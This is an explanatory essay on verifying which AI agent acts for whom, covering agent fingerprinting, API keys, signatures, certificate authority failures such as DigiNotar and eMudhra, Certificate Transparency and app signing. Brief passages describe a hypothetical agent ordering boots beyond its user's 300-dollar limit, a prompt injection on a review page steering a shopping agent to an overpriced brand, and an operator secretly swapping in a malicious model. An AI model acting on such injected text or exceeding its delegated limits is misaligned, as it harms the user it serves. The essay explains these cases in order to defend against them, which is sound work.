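# Agent identity and trust registries: verifying which AI agent acts for whom

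## What it means to identify an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as searching websites, filling in forms or paying for goods. Agent identification is how a website, an app or another agent establishes which agent it is dealing with, who runs that agent and whom it acts for. Websites have long had to distinguish people from automated programs. Agents make this harder because many use ordinary browsers and do things that only people did until recently, including spending money.

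Take a purchase. Ana asks a shopping agent to buy her a pair of running shoes for at most 120 dollars. The agent finds a pair for 110 dollars and sends an order to an online shop. Ana is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The company that runs the agent is its operator, and it may have built the agent on a model from a different company. The shop is the verifier, the party that checks claims about identity. All the shop has is a request that arrived over the network, and before shipping anything its staff might ask:

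1. Who developed the agent's software, and the model underneath it?
2. Which code and which model are running right now?
3. Who operates the agent?
4. Which user sent it?
5. What did that user allow it to do?
6. Will it behave well, for instance by ordering one pair and not forty?

An identity check can settle some of these but not others. Proof that a request came from a certain operator does not show that Ana exists, and proof of Ana's consent gives no information about the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for identifiers that establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. Such identifiers would cover most of the list, but not whether the agent will behave well.

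*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) addresses the same confusion from the technical side. People use "the agent's identity" for the trained model, for a configured deployment with its prompt and tools, for one running process, and for the authority that a person has delegated. Evidence about one does not carry over to the others. A certificate for a running process shows that the process communicating is a trusted one, but not what it will do next. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, contains nothing that ties it to the model the operator has actually loaded.

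### Names, addresses and shared secrets

A shop would probably look first at the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself to a website. The sender can write anything in this line, and Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, calls such headers "trivially spoofed". Many agents have no distinctive name. Of the 30 agents whose public documentation *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers, seven had stable user-agent strings and published IP address ranges, while six used strings resembling Chrome's along with home or local IP addresses. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used marker strings on test websites to work out which visitors collected content for which chatbots. Visitors for one chatbot, Solar, identified themselves as Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge.

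The IP address, the number that routes traffic back to the sender, is harder to fake, but it belongs to a network connection, not an agent. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent 12 tools, six of them AI agents, to test websites they had built. Agents running on a user's own computer used that user's address and shared its good reputation. Two cloud agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, came through 35 and 34 different networks, apparently using home connections rented from proxy services. A classifier using only IP data classified visitors correctly about 60% of the time. Nottingham points out that blocking an address also shuts out everyone else behind it, and that an honest bot loses its reputation when it moves to a new hosting provider.

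Sites can do better by fingerprinting, or combining many small technical or behavioural traits. When Fayolle and colleagues added details of the connection and the browser, accuracy rose to 99.3%. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movement while seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Their classifier detected all seven agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a large web security company, detected one. These are strong results for known agents under test conditions, but the human baseline in the first study came from the researchers' own machines, and developers can change how an agent behaves. Even with a perfect fingerprint, the shop would learn only which product had called, and nothing about Ana or her 120 dollars.

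A shared API key works more like a password: a service gives a customer a long secret string, which the customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who copies the string can pose as the customer, and if ten agents share one key, the service cannot tell from its logs which one sent a request. In a survey of 285 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, 44% reported using static API keys for agents or planning to, and only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system across all their environments. In the association's second survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% of 228 respondents relied on shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. Companies that sell identity products paid for both surveys, so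 the exact figures call for some caution. Secrets of this kind also leak. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28.65 million new ones in code posted publicly on GitHub in 2025, though GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the subject.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, gives the limits of all three methods as the reason for its *Web Bot Auth* working group, which is drafting cryptographic ways for automated programs to show websites who runs them.

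### Keys, signatures, hashes and certificates

Cryptographic identification uses a key pair, two mathematically linked values. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The operator's software computes a digital signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature against the message, but the public key does not help them create a new signature. The shop therefore holds nothing a thief could use to impersonate the agent, which is the main advantage over an API key.

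Messages can be long, so software usually signs a hash of the message instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. If someone changes "one pair" to "forty pairs" in an order, the hash changes too, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find a second message with the same hash as the first.

The signature scheme RSA shows the arithmetic on a toy scale. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key the number 7, and suppose that the hash of Ana's order is 4. The agent computes the signature as the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33:

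4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

The shop raises the signature to the power 3 and again takes the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back 4.

This matches the hash of the order, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the order so that its hash was 9, the shop would still have got 4 from the signature, and the check would have failed. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

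A public key on its own carries no name. A certificate supplies one: it is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain party, and the signer is usually a certificate authority, an organisation whose public key verifiers already hold. One gap remains. A signature stays valid when someone copies it, so an eavesdropper could record Ana's signed order and send it again. Challenge-response closes the gap by making each signature cover something new:

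1. The agent sends the order together with the operator's certificate.
2. The shop checks the certificate authority's signature on the certificate and takes from it the operator's name and public key.
3. The shop sends back a random number that it has never used before, say 58213.
4. The agent joins the order, the shop's name and 58213 into one message, hashes it, and signs the hash with the operator's private key.
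5. The shop builds the same message, hashes it, and checks the signature with the public key from the certificate.

If the check passes, someone with access to the operator's private key signed this order for this shop after the shop chose its number. A recording of yesterday's answer fails because it contains a different number. A dishonest shop cannot pass the agent's answer on to an honest one, because the answer contains the dishonest shop's name. The steps vary between real protocols. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes one in which the client signs its outgoing requests and the server verifies them.

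A thief with a stolen private key would pass the shop's check, and so would an operator that had invented Ana. The shop also doesn't know which model chose the shoes. Publishing a hash of the model is of limited help, because a hash shows that two files match, and the shop cannot see which file the operator has loaded. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an operator registers a valid identity, builds a good reputation, then secretly swaps in a malicious model. The paper proposes comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what its declared model should produce, which can at best catch the swap after the behaviour has changed.

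### Authentication, authorisation and reputation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, authorisation determines what that party may do, and reputation is a record of how it has behaved before. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) also treats authentication and authorisation as separate problems. In the five steps of Ana's order, the shop authenticated the operator. Every step would still have succeeded if the agent had exceeded her limit by ordering boots for 300 dollars. To catch this, the shop would have needed evidence of the limit, such as a statement signed by Ana.

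Systems often cover one of these functions and leave the others to someone else. The IETF group's charter covers authenticating the agent but excludes authenticating the end user and assigning reputations to bots. A shop that relied on such a standard alone would know who the operator is but nothing about Ana. Reputation also depends on a lasting identifier, because an operator that can easily get new keys can use them to escape a bad record.

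Passing all three checks does not guarantee that an agent will act as its user wants. A model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Prompt injection can also change what an agent does. Suppose a review page contains hidden text instructing shopping agents to prefer one overpriced brand, and Ana's agent orders a poor pair for 119 dollars. The signature is still valid, the price is within her limit and the operator's record is clean.

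### Counting agents

Treating "the agent" as one thing, as the discussion so far has done, is often a simplification. An operator may run thousands of copies of one configuration at once. If they all sign with the same key, a shop that receives two orders cannot tell whether one copy bought twice or two copies served two customers. The operator may also rewrite the prompt, replace the model or add a payment tool while keeping the same key. Ana's agent may start sub-agents, one to compare prices and another to fill in the order form, perhaps on models from different companies. Each agent in that chain should pass on less authority than it received, so that the price-comparing sub-agent cannot pay for anything.

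Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, list six sources of trouble:

- Swarms of copies may or may not act as a unit.
- Models from different companies can work together on one task.
- An agent can outlive all of its original parts, like the ship of Theseus.
- Some instances exist for moments and others for years.
- A copy may include the model alone, or also its prompt and past conversation, and it is unclear which copy continues the original.
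- Nobody can yet read an agent's goals from its model, so observers have to infer them from behaviour.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties every action to a human principal, from thick identity, which picks out agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity seems to be enough for Ana's shoes, since the shop needs someone to bill and someone to pursue if the payment fails. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need thick identity too, because people cannot fully control their agents, and penalizing an agent deters it only if the law identifies the right one. This argument assumes that agents respond to penalties as goal-seeking actors would, which they defend at length against the view that agents are mere tools. As a remedy, they propose a company-like legal entity, the "A-corp", with identifiable human owners and AI managers. Only acts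 that bear its digital certificate would count as its own, so a court could attribute an act without first deciding how many agents took part.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, used a more modest unit, the instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. Each ID would hold attributes, such as safety documentation or a record of past incidents, and a unique string with one part for the system and one for the instance. A reloaded session would tentatively keep its ID, a new branch of a conversation would get its own, and a fine-tuned model would count as a new system. IDs would also link each instance to any instances it creates. If an agent started many sub-agents to make scam phone calls, investigators could trace any call back to that agent, although a user could break the chain by manually pasting one session's contents into another.

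Chan and colleagues named three attacks that an ID scheme has to withstand. Someone may alter an ID in transit, forge one in another party's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, signatures against forgery, and a cryptographic link between the ID and the instance's output against use with a different instance. The recipient must still trust the issuer, who may have got the facts wrong.

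They recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and said services should stay open to instances without IDs. They worried that owners would lend out their IDs and that lasting IDs would let companies track users across sites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added that IDs could reveal an agent that harms people on several platforms, but that attackers could also use them to single out particular agents and their users. Neither work settled what to do about people who run an agent on their own computer, with no company to issue its ID. For these cases, Chan and colleagues suggested a model based on Let's Encrypt, a service that automated issuing certificates to websites.

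## Website certificates and the authorities that issue them

Ana's agent has to reach the right shop before it can prove anything to the shop. Websites have used certificates to prove their identity to visitors since the 1990s, and several agent identity systems reuse the same parts: authorities that check names, chains of signatures, and public logs. Their use on the web has also shown how these parts fail.

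### How a browser checks a website

When a browser connects to a shop at, say, shoes.example, the server sends a certificate containing the site's domain name, a public key, a start date, an end date and a certificate authority's signature. It usually sends one or more intermediate certificates as well. Authorities keep their most valuable private keys, the root keys, offline. They use them to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which do the daily work of signing for websites. The browser then checks that:

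1. The domain name in the certificate matches the address the user asked for.
2. Today's date falls between the start and end dates.
3. The signatures form an unbroken chain. The intermediate's public key has to verify the signature on the shop's certificate, and the root's public key has to verify the one on the intermediate's certificate.
4. The root is in the browser's root store, the list of authorities that it accepts without further proof.
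5. The server holds the private key that belongs to the certificate. The server shows this by signing data from the current connection, including a random number from the browser, much as Ana's agent signed the shop's number.

Chrome may show the user a warning or an error page if the chain doesn't lead to a root it trusts, according to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026). Other programs make the same checks, but ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* notes that a browser, an operating system and an old server image may all have different root stores, so one can accept a site that another rejects.

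Before signing, the authority has to find out whether the applicant controls the domain. Many sites now handle this through ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment), a protocol that lets the site's software and the authority's software do the whole job without a person:

1. The shop's software creates an account key pair and asks the authority for a certificate for shoes.example.
2. The authority sends back a random string.
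3. The software puts a file on shoes.example, at a location that the protocol prescribes, containing the string and a hash of the account's public key. Alternatively, it adds a value derived from them to the domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns domain names into IP addresses.
4. The authority looks up the file or the record, preferably from several points on the internet, so that an attacker who controls one network route cannot fool it.
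5. The software sends the public key for the new certificate, and the authority signs it.

Passing the check shows that whoever ran the software could change shoes.example at that moment, but the authority does not learn who that was. A swindler can get a certificate for sh0es.example, with a zero, just as easily, because he controls that domain.

### A verified name that misled

Such a certificate has domain validation, the lowest of three levels. For organisation validation, the authority also confirms that the organisation exists, typically by checking a government register, and puts its name in the certificate. Extended validation adds stricter legal checks, including whether the applicant is authorised to act for the company. The cryptography is the same at every level. For years, browser makers displayed the company's name beside or instead of the address for sites with extended validation,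 hoping that users would rely on the vetted name.

In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that a site with an extended validation certificate could still mislead users about who ran it. He set up a company in Kentucky named "Stripe, Inc", the same name as a large payments company, which was possible because American states keep separate company registers. The Kentucky Secretary of State's entry for *Stripe, Inc* has a filing date of 6 December. According to the software developer Willison in *Extended Validation is Broken*, the company cost 100 dollars and the certificate 77. Safari then showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the site's address, so an attacker using this trick would not have needed a convincing domain name.

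The certificate was accurate, since Carroll did own a Kentucky company called Stripe. Comodo CA, the authority that issued it, still revoked it in March 2018, and its senior managers took up the case only after Carroll objected publicly, according to *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*, published by Sectigo (Comodo CA's later name). Chrome and Firefox moved company names out of the address bar in 2019. A legal name is much less useful to a shopper who glances at it for a second than to someone who wants to sue and will look up the state and registration number.

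### DigiNotar

Carroll's certificate was accurate, but in the summer of 2011 an intruder obtained hundreds of false ones from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the network segment with the signing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it could find, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. It did not report the attack promptly, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

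DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every Google subdomain. The certificate worked even though Google was not DigiNotar's customer, because a browser normally accepts any authority in its root store for any domain. In August someone used it to intercept traffic on a large scale, probably by corrupting DNS records so that people trying to reach Google were sent to an impostor's server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several may share an address and some older browsers left no trace in the data.

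Those data came from DigiNotar's server, which logged browsers' requests to check whether the Google certificate was still valid. The check failed because DigiNotar had no record of having issued the certificate, and such servers normally returned "good" for any certificate they had no record of, as Prins (2011) explains in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*. The attack came to light in late August because Chrome warned a user in Iran, who posted about it in a Google forum. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used for its own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. If the attacker had impersonated a company that did not make a browser, the interception might have gone on much longer.

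An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, but an intruder still created false DigiNotar certificates. Investigators identified 531 of them and said the list was incomplete, because the intruder had tampered with the logs on the signing servers. The intruder could also have made certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. Nobody could therefore tell genuine certificates from false ones, so the only safe course was to reject them all. Microsoft, Mozilla and Google removed the company's root certificates from their products, and DigiNotar went bankrupt, as SecurityWeek reported.

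### Certificate Transparency

Google could not have known about the false certificate until someone used it. Certificate Transparency, which the DigiNotar attack prompted, makes certificates public when authorities issue them. Several organisations run public logs, and many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed evidence from at least two logs. Domain owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested.

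This would achieve little if a log's operator could quietly delete an entry, so the logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes. In a log with eight certificates, C1 to C8, the operator's software hashes each certificate to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. It pairs and hashes the four results in the same way to get h1234 and h5678, then does the same with those two to get a single root hash, which depends on every certificate in the log. (The root hash is unrelated to root certificates.) The operator signs and publishes the root hash.

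To prove that C3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Anyone who has C3 and the published root hash can then do the following:

1. Hash C3 to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4, and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34, and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 and h5678, hash them, and compare the result with the published root hash.

If C3 were missing, the operator would have to find other values that produced the same root hash, which a sound hash function makes infeasible. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so 30 hashes are enough for a billion certificates.

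The same tree exposes changes to old entries. Suppose an observer saved the root hash, h1234, when the log held four certificates. Once the log has grown to eight, the observer asks for h5678, joins it to h1234 and checks that the hash of the two equals the new root hash. If the operator had altered C2 in the meantime, the check would fail. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so observers also need to compare the root hashes they receive. Browsers mostly leave this work to others. A certificate usually comes with a signed promise from each log to include it, and independent monitors check whether the operators keep those promises.

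A log cannot stop an authority from signing a false certificate, and it exposes one only if somebody checks the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a DNS service that Cloudflare runs. Fina said that it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong addresses. The certificates were in the public logs, yet Cloudflare, which operates such a log, learned of them from outsiders. Cloudflare accepts in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it should have caught them sooner. It found no evidence of abuse, but notes that most DNS software, unlike browsers, does not require certificates to be in a log.

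### Revocation and short lifetimes

After someone finds a bad certificate, browsers have to learn about it. Authorities have traditionally published lists of revoked certificates or answered browsers' queries about individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the system that failed at DigiNotar. The industry has since fixed that fault. According to a policy document from ISRG (2023), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, OCSP servers have been forbidden since August 2013 to return "good" for certificates that the authority never issued.

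Each OCSP query, in which a browser asks an authority whether a certificate has been revoked, slows down the page and reveals to the authority which site someone is visiting. Browsers have generally loaded the page when no answer came, because otherwise a broken OCSP server would block every site that depended on it. An attacker who can intercept a connection can therefore usually avoid the check by blocking the query. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), adopted by the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, says that authorities often fail to revoke certificates on time even when they know which ones are bad. Browser makers now gather revocations themselves and send them out in compact lists, which works better but helps only their own users.

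Expiry needs no message from anyone, only a clock. The ballot therefore cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates in stages, and *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

By the last of these dates, authorities will also have to recheck who controls a domain if the previous check is more than 10 days old. Someone who steals a private key, or who sells a domain but keeps the key, will then be able to misuse the certificate for at most 47 days, even if nobody revokes it. Stealing a key takes no great skill. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, report that more than 430,000 private keys were leaked on GitHub in 2025.

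Twenty-five authorities voted for the schedule, none voted against it and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted were in favour. One abstainer, the Taiwanese authority TWCA, thought the last step too drastic and worried that sites which fail to automate renewal might give up encryption altogether, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Recent events suggest that this worry has some basis. In July 2026 the authority HARICA had to revoke certificates that broke its own rules, twice in quick succession. In *Information on HARICA Incidents*, the Czech academic network CESNET asked administrators to replace the certificates within days and urged those without ACME to adopt it. Replacement is routine with automation. When Let's Encrypt announced a fault in some of its intermediate certificates in *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*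 (2026), its servers were already signalling to sites' ACME software to renew.

### eMudhra, and who can remove an authority

Short lifetimes do not help when an authority's own signing key is compromised, since whoever has the key can issue new certificates. In October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne found that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority. Each key should have been a random number of about 116 digits. Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* lists the actual keys: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Six of them could sign certificates for any website, and the other two could sign software. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* traces the error to one line in a script eMudhra's staff had written to move keys between two makes of secure hardware. The line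 kept only the first byte of each key. The certificates were public for almost 18 months, and eMudhra passed two audits in that time.

Wayne reported the keys on 17 October. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates the same day, followed by Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site that Mozilla's Dennis Jackson set up, notes that the transparency logs held no certificates from these intermediates. Attackers therefore could not have used the keys against browsers that insist on logging, but nobody knows whether they used them against other software. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* says that command-line tools on its computers, such as curl and git, ignored the block and needed a software update. Removing eMudhra's root did not fully solve the problem either, because Sectigo had also signed the weak intermediates,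 which gave them a second valid chain. Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik warns in *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* (2026) that millions of older devices may trust the certificates for years, or forever.

Mozilla removed the root certificate above the weak intermediates within days, and Google and Apple moved to do the same. In November eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates after finding that their keys had passed through ordinary computer memory. Microsoft then set 16 November as the date for removing all ten of eMudhra's remaining roots, and eMudhra said that Apple would stop trusting them on 30 November. Google and Mozilla chose to let older certificates expire. By then eMudhra had decided to leave the website certificate business. It estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing, according to Help Net Security's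 *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026).

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla hold most of the power to remove an authority, because each decides through its own root programme which authorities its products trust. The CA/Browser Forum sets minimum rules, but each company can add its own and use its own judgement. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* states that an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it. On that basis, Google stopped trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary in 2025, after a year of what it considered poor conduct. Mozilla and Microsoft dropped TrustCor in 2022 over apparent ties to a spyware vendor, as TechTarget's *Mozilla, Microsoft drop Trustcor as root certificate authority* reports. The four organisations have a lot of discretion, but it has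 worked better than the audits, which missed both DigiNotar's weaknesses and eMudhra's keys.

### What carries over to agents

Agent registries can reuse the way certificate authorities verify who controls a domain name. If the company behind Ana's agent controls agentco.example, an authority can confirm this automatically and cheaply, and the shop can then link the agent's requests to that domain. But the website certificate itself may not be usable for this, because it authenticates a server, and an agent visiting a shop is a client. The underlying protocol also allows client certificates, but public authorities are ceasing to issue website certificates that double as client certificates. SSL.com stopped in September 2025, according to its *October 2025 Cybersecurity Roundup* (2025). An operator therefore needs a different kind of certificate or another way to sign its requests.

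Logging also works for agents, and the Agent Name Service, an agent directory, includes a log. An operator could watch such a log for false entries under its domain, much as site owners do now. Ana would have a harder time finding an agent that falsely claims to act for her, because she would need a public record with her name in it, which most shoppers would not want.

Removing bad issuers may be the hardest part of the web's system to copy for agents. It works on the web because four organisations can update most of the world's browsers within days. With agents, the verifier is often the shop's own server, the kind of software that lagged behind in the eMudhra case. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* explains that a background service may leave certificate checks to a library, a programming language's runtime or the operating system, so its owner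 may not know which list to correct. Failures can also spread between identity systems. Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* reports that in September 2026, a month before the weak keys came to light, the foundation in charge of Legal Entity Identifiers (standard codes that each identify one registered organisation) appointed eMudhra as a validation agent for India.

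Web certificates never had to show whom their holder acts for, because a shop's website acts for the shop. The operator's certificate doesn't name Ana, so even if the authority that issued it made no mistakes, the shop would need separate evidence that she sent the agent.

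## App signing on phones and computers

Ana probably got her shopping agent as an app, and her phone checked its signature before installing it. The cryptography is much the same as for websites, but an app's signature covers a file instead of a live connection. If the check succeeds, someone with the right private key signed the package and nobody has changed it since. The check doesn't show whether the code is safe. It also doesn't show who wrote the code, because the holder of a key can sign other people's work. Google, for instance, holds the signing keys for most newer apps on Google Play and signs the apps for their developers.

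The phone also needs a rule about whose keys to accept. Apple issues certificates to developers and scans their software before release, while Android accepted any key for most of its history.

### How a Mac checks an app

Nearly all iPhone apps come through Apple's App Store, where Apple reviews them. Macs also run software downloaded from the web. A developer distributing a Mac app this way joins Apple's developer programme for 99 dollars a year, and Apple checks the developer's identity and issues a certificate. The developer signs the app and uploads it to Apple for notarisation, an automated scan for malicious code and signing faults. If the scan finds no problems, Apple issues a ticket for that exact version, which the developer can attach to the app.

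The browser marks a downloaded app as coming from the internet. When the user first opens it, the Mac does the following:

1. It checks the developer's signature against the app's contents.
2. It follows the chain of certificates up to Apple's root and checks that Apple has not revoked the developer's certificate.
3. It looks for the notarisation ticket, either attached to the app or on Apple's servers.
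4. It scans the app for malware that Apple already knows about.
5. It asks the user to confirm that they want to open the app.

By default, a Mac won't open an app without a ticket, though the user can override this in the system settings. If an app turns out to be harmful, Apple can withdraw the ticket for one version or revoke the developer's certificate. Apple does the work that certificate authorities and browser makers share on the web, so it can act quickly, but developers it refuses cannot apply to anyone else.

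### How Android checks an app

An Android app arrives as an APK, a package file that contains the code, a signature and a certificate. Developers make the certificate themselves and sign it with their own private key. They can write any name in it, so the phone ignores the name and uses only the key:

1. The phone checks the signature against the package, using the public key in the certificate.
2. It reads the package name, an identifier such as com.agentco.shopper.
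3. If it has no app with that name, it installs the new one, whoever's key it is.
4. If it already has one, it compares the two certificates. When they match, the new version replaces the old one and takes over its data. When they differ, the phone refuses, unless the package includes a statement signed with the old key that authorises the new one.

The comparison in the last step ensures that an update comes from whoever signed the installed version, a property called update continuity. Ana's agent may have stored her login for the shop. Without the comparison, anyone who persuaded her to install a package with the same name could read that login. The method needs no authority and lets developers stay anonymous.

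On Android, app signing does not protect users the first time they install an app. A scammer can copy the name and icon of a bank's app, choose a new package name and sign the copy with a new key. If Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, detects the fake, the scammer can make another key in seconds.

### Android developer verification

Google decided to attach developers' names to signing keys. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) announced that users would be able to install an app on certified devices, which ship with Google's services, only if its developer was verified. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites a figure from F-Droid, an app store for open-source software, that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. Frey mainly argues that verification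 would hinder repeat offenders, who currently release another harmful app soon after Google takes one down. She compares it to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search, because Google confirms who the developer is but does not review the app.

Frey reported over 50 times more malware from internet sources than among apps on Google Play. By March 2026, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times. Neither post gives the counts behind its ratio. The ratios are a good reason to worry about apps from outside the store, but they don't show how much of that malware an identity check would prevent.

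Developers must give Google their legal name, address, email address and phone number, and may have to upload government identification, according to Google's *Elevating Android security to keep it open and safe*. Organisations also need a verified website and a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier from the data company Dun & Bradstreet. The fee is 25 dollars, according to UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027*.

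The developer then registers each package name together with the SHA-256 hash of the certificate for its signing key. For an existing app, Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* describes a form of challenge-response in which Google supplies a snippet of text and the developer puts it into an APK, signs the APK and uploads it. Because nobody kept a central list, two developers may have used the same package name for years. If so, a developer whose key accounts for more than half of the known installs has priority. If nobody has a majority, anyone with at least 50 installs may register, and if nobody has that many, the first to apply gets the name.

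A new system service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered the app. The registration requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google had planned to cover every app installed there from the start, but narrowed the first phase to seven stores, including its own, Samsung's and Xiaomi's. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with the same seven stores and extends to all sources over several months. Developers have registered millions of apps, which account for more than 99% of installs. That figure is weak evidence about small developers, because a few popular apps make up a large share of installs.

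### Objections and concessions

F-Droid objects to Google's registration rule because of how it publishes apps. Its staff check an app's source code, compile it themselves and usually sign the result with F-Droid's own key, according to heise online's *F-Droid*. Users can then trust that the app matches its published source, whoever the developer is. In September 2025, F-Droid argued that it cannot make volunteer developers register with Google. It also said it could not register some 3,800 apps in its own name, because that would "seize exclusive distribution rights" to other people's work. It predicted that the rule would end the project in its present form.

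Others objected to the loss of anonymity. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of a developer whose app helps dissidents avoid surveillance in a country where distributing it could lead to prosecution. The developer would have to trust Google not to hand over their details when the government asks. In February 2026, Nextcloud, which makes open-source office software, published an open letter with 41 signatories. They added that sanctions prevent Google from registering developers in some countries. They also objected that Google would be able to disable any app on any certified device, including apps distributed outside its store, and would learn what its competitors were developing. They considered Android's existing protections sufficient.

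Google began to make concessions in November 2025, when it promised a way for experienced users to install unregistered apps and a limited account for students and hobbyists, according to Jacobs in *Android won't kill sideloading after all*. Forsythe (2026) describes the installation process, called the "advanced flow", in *Android developer verification*. The user switches on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits a day and then confirms with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Forsythe says these steps are meant to disrupt phone scams, in which the criminal stays on the line, creates panic and talks the victim through each warning. The restart ends the call, and the wait gives the victim time to ask someone. Users who install apps from a connected computer with Android's developer tools don't have to wait. The hobbyist accounts require neither a fee nor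 government identification, and Google has since raised their limit from 20 devices to 50.

These changes help people who know what they want to install, and developers with a few dozen users. An anonymous developer will still struggle to reach the general public, since few people will wait a day for an app. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a reader poll in which 82% called the process overkill or thought it made Android less open, though enthusiasts are not typical phone owners. The campaign site Keep Android Open points out that the exemption runs through Google's services, so Google can tighten or remove it without an operating system update. The developers of LineageOS, an Android variant without Google's services, took a more moderate view. They said that the fraud is real and that the extra control is convenient for Google,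 as quoted in *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026).

### Signed malware

Keep Android Open also argues that malware authors can simply register. Windows offers some evidence on this, because its code-signing certificates come from authorities that are supposed to check the applicant's identity. For *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș collected signed malware found on real computers and examined how its makers had obtained the signatures. A certificate used to sign both ordinary programs and malware was probably stolen. One used only for malware was more likely issued to an applicant who had deceived the authority by posing as a real company or setting up a shell company.

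Of the 325 malware samples, 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Authorities had revoked only 27 of those certificates. Windows also keeps accepting a signature after its certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows that the file was signed before then. The other 136 samples had malformed signatures, such as ones copied from genuine programs. These should have been rejected because the hashes do not match, but 34 antivirus products failed to check them properly. Because the study started from malware, it can't be used to estimate what share of signed software is harmful, but it does show that identity checks left room for fraud as well as theft.

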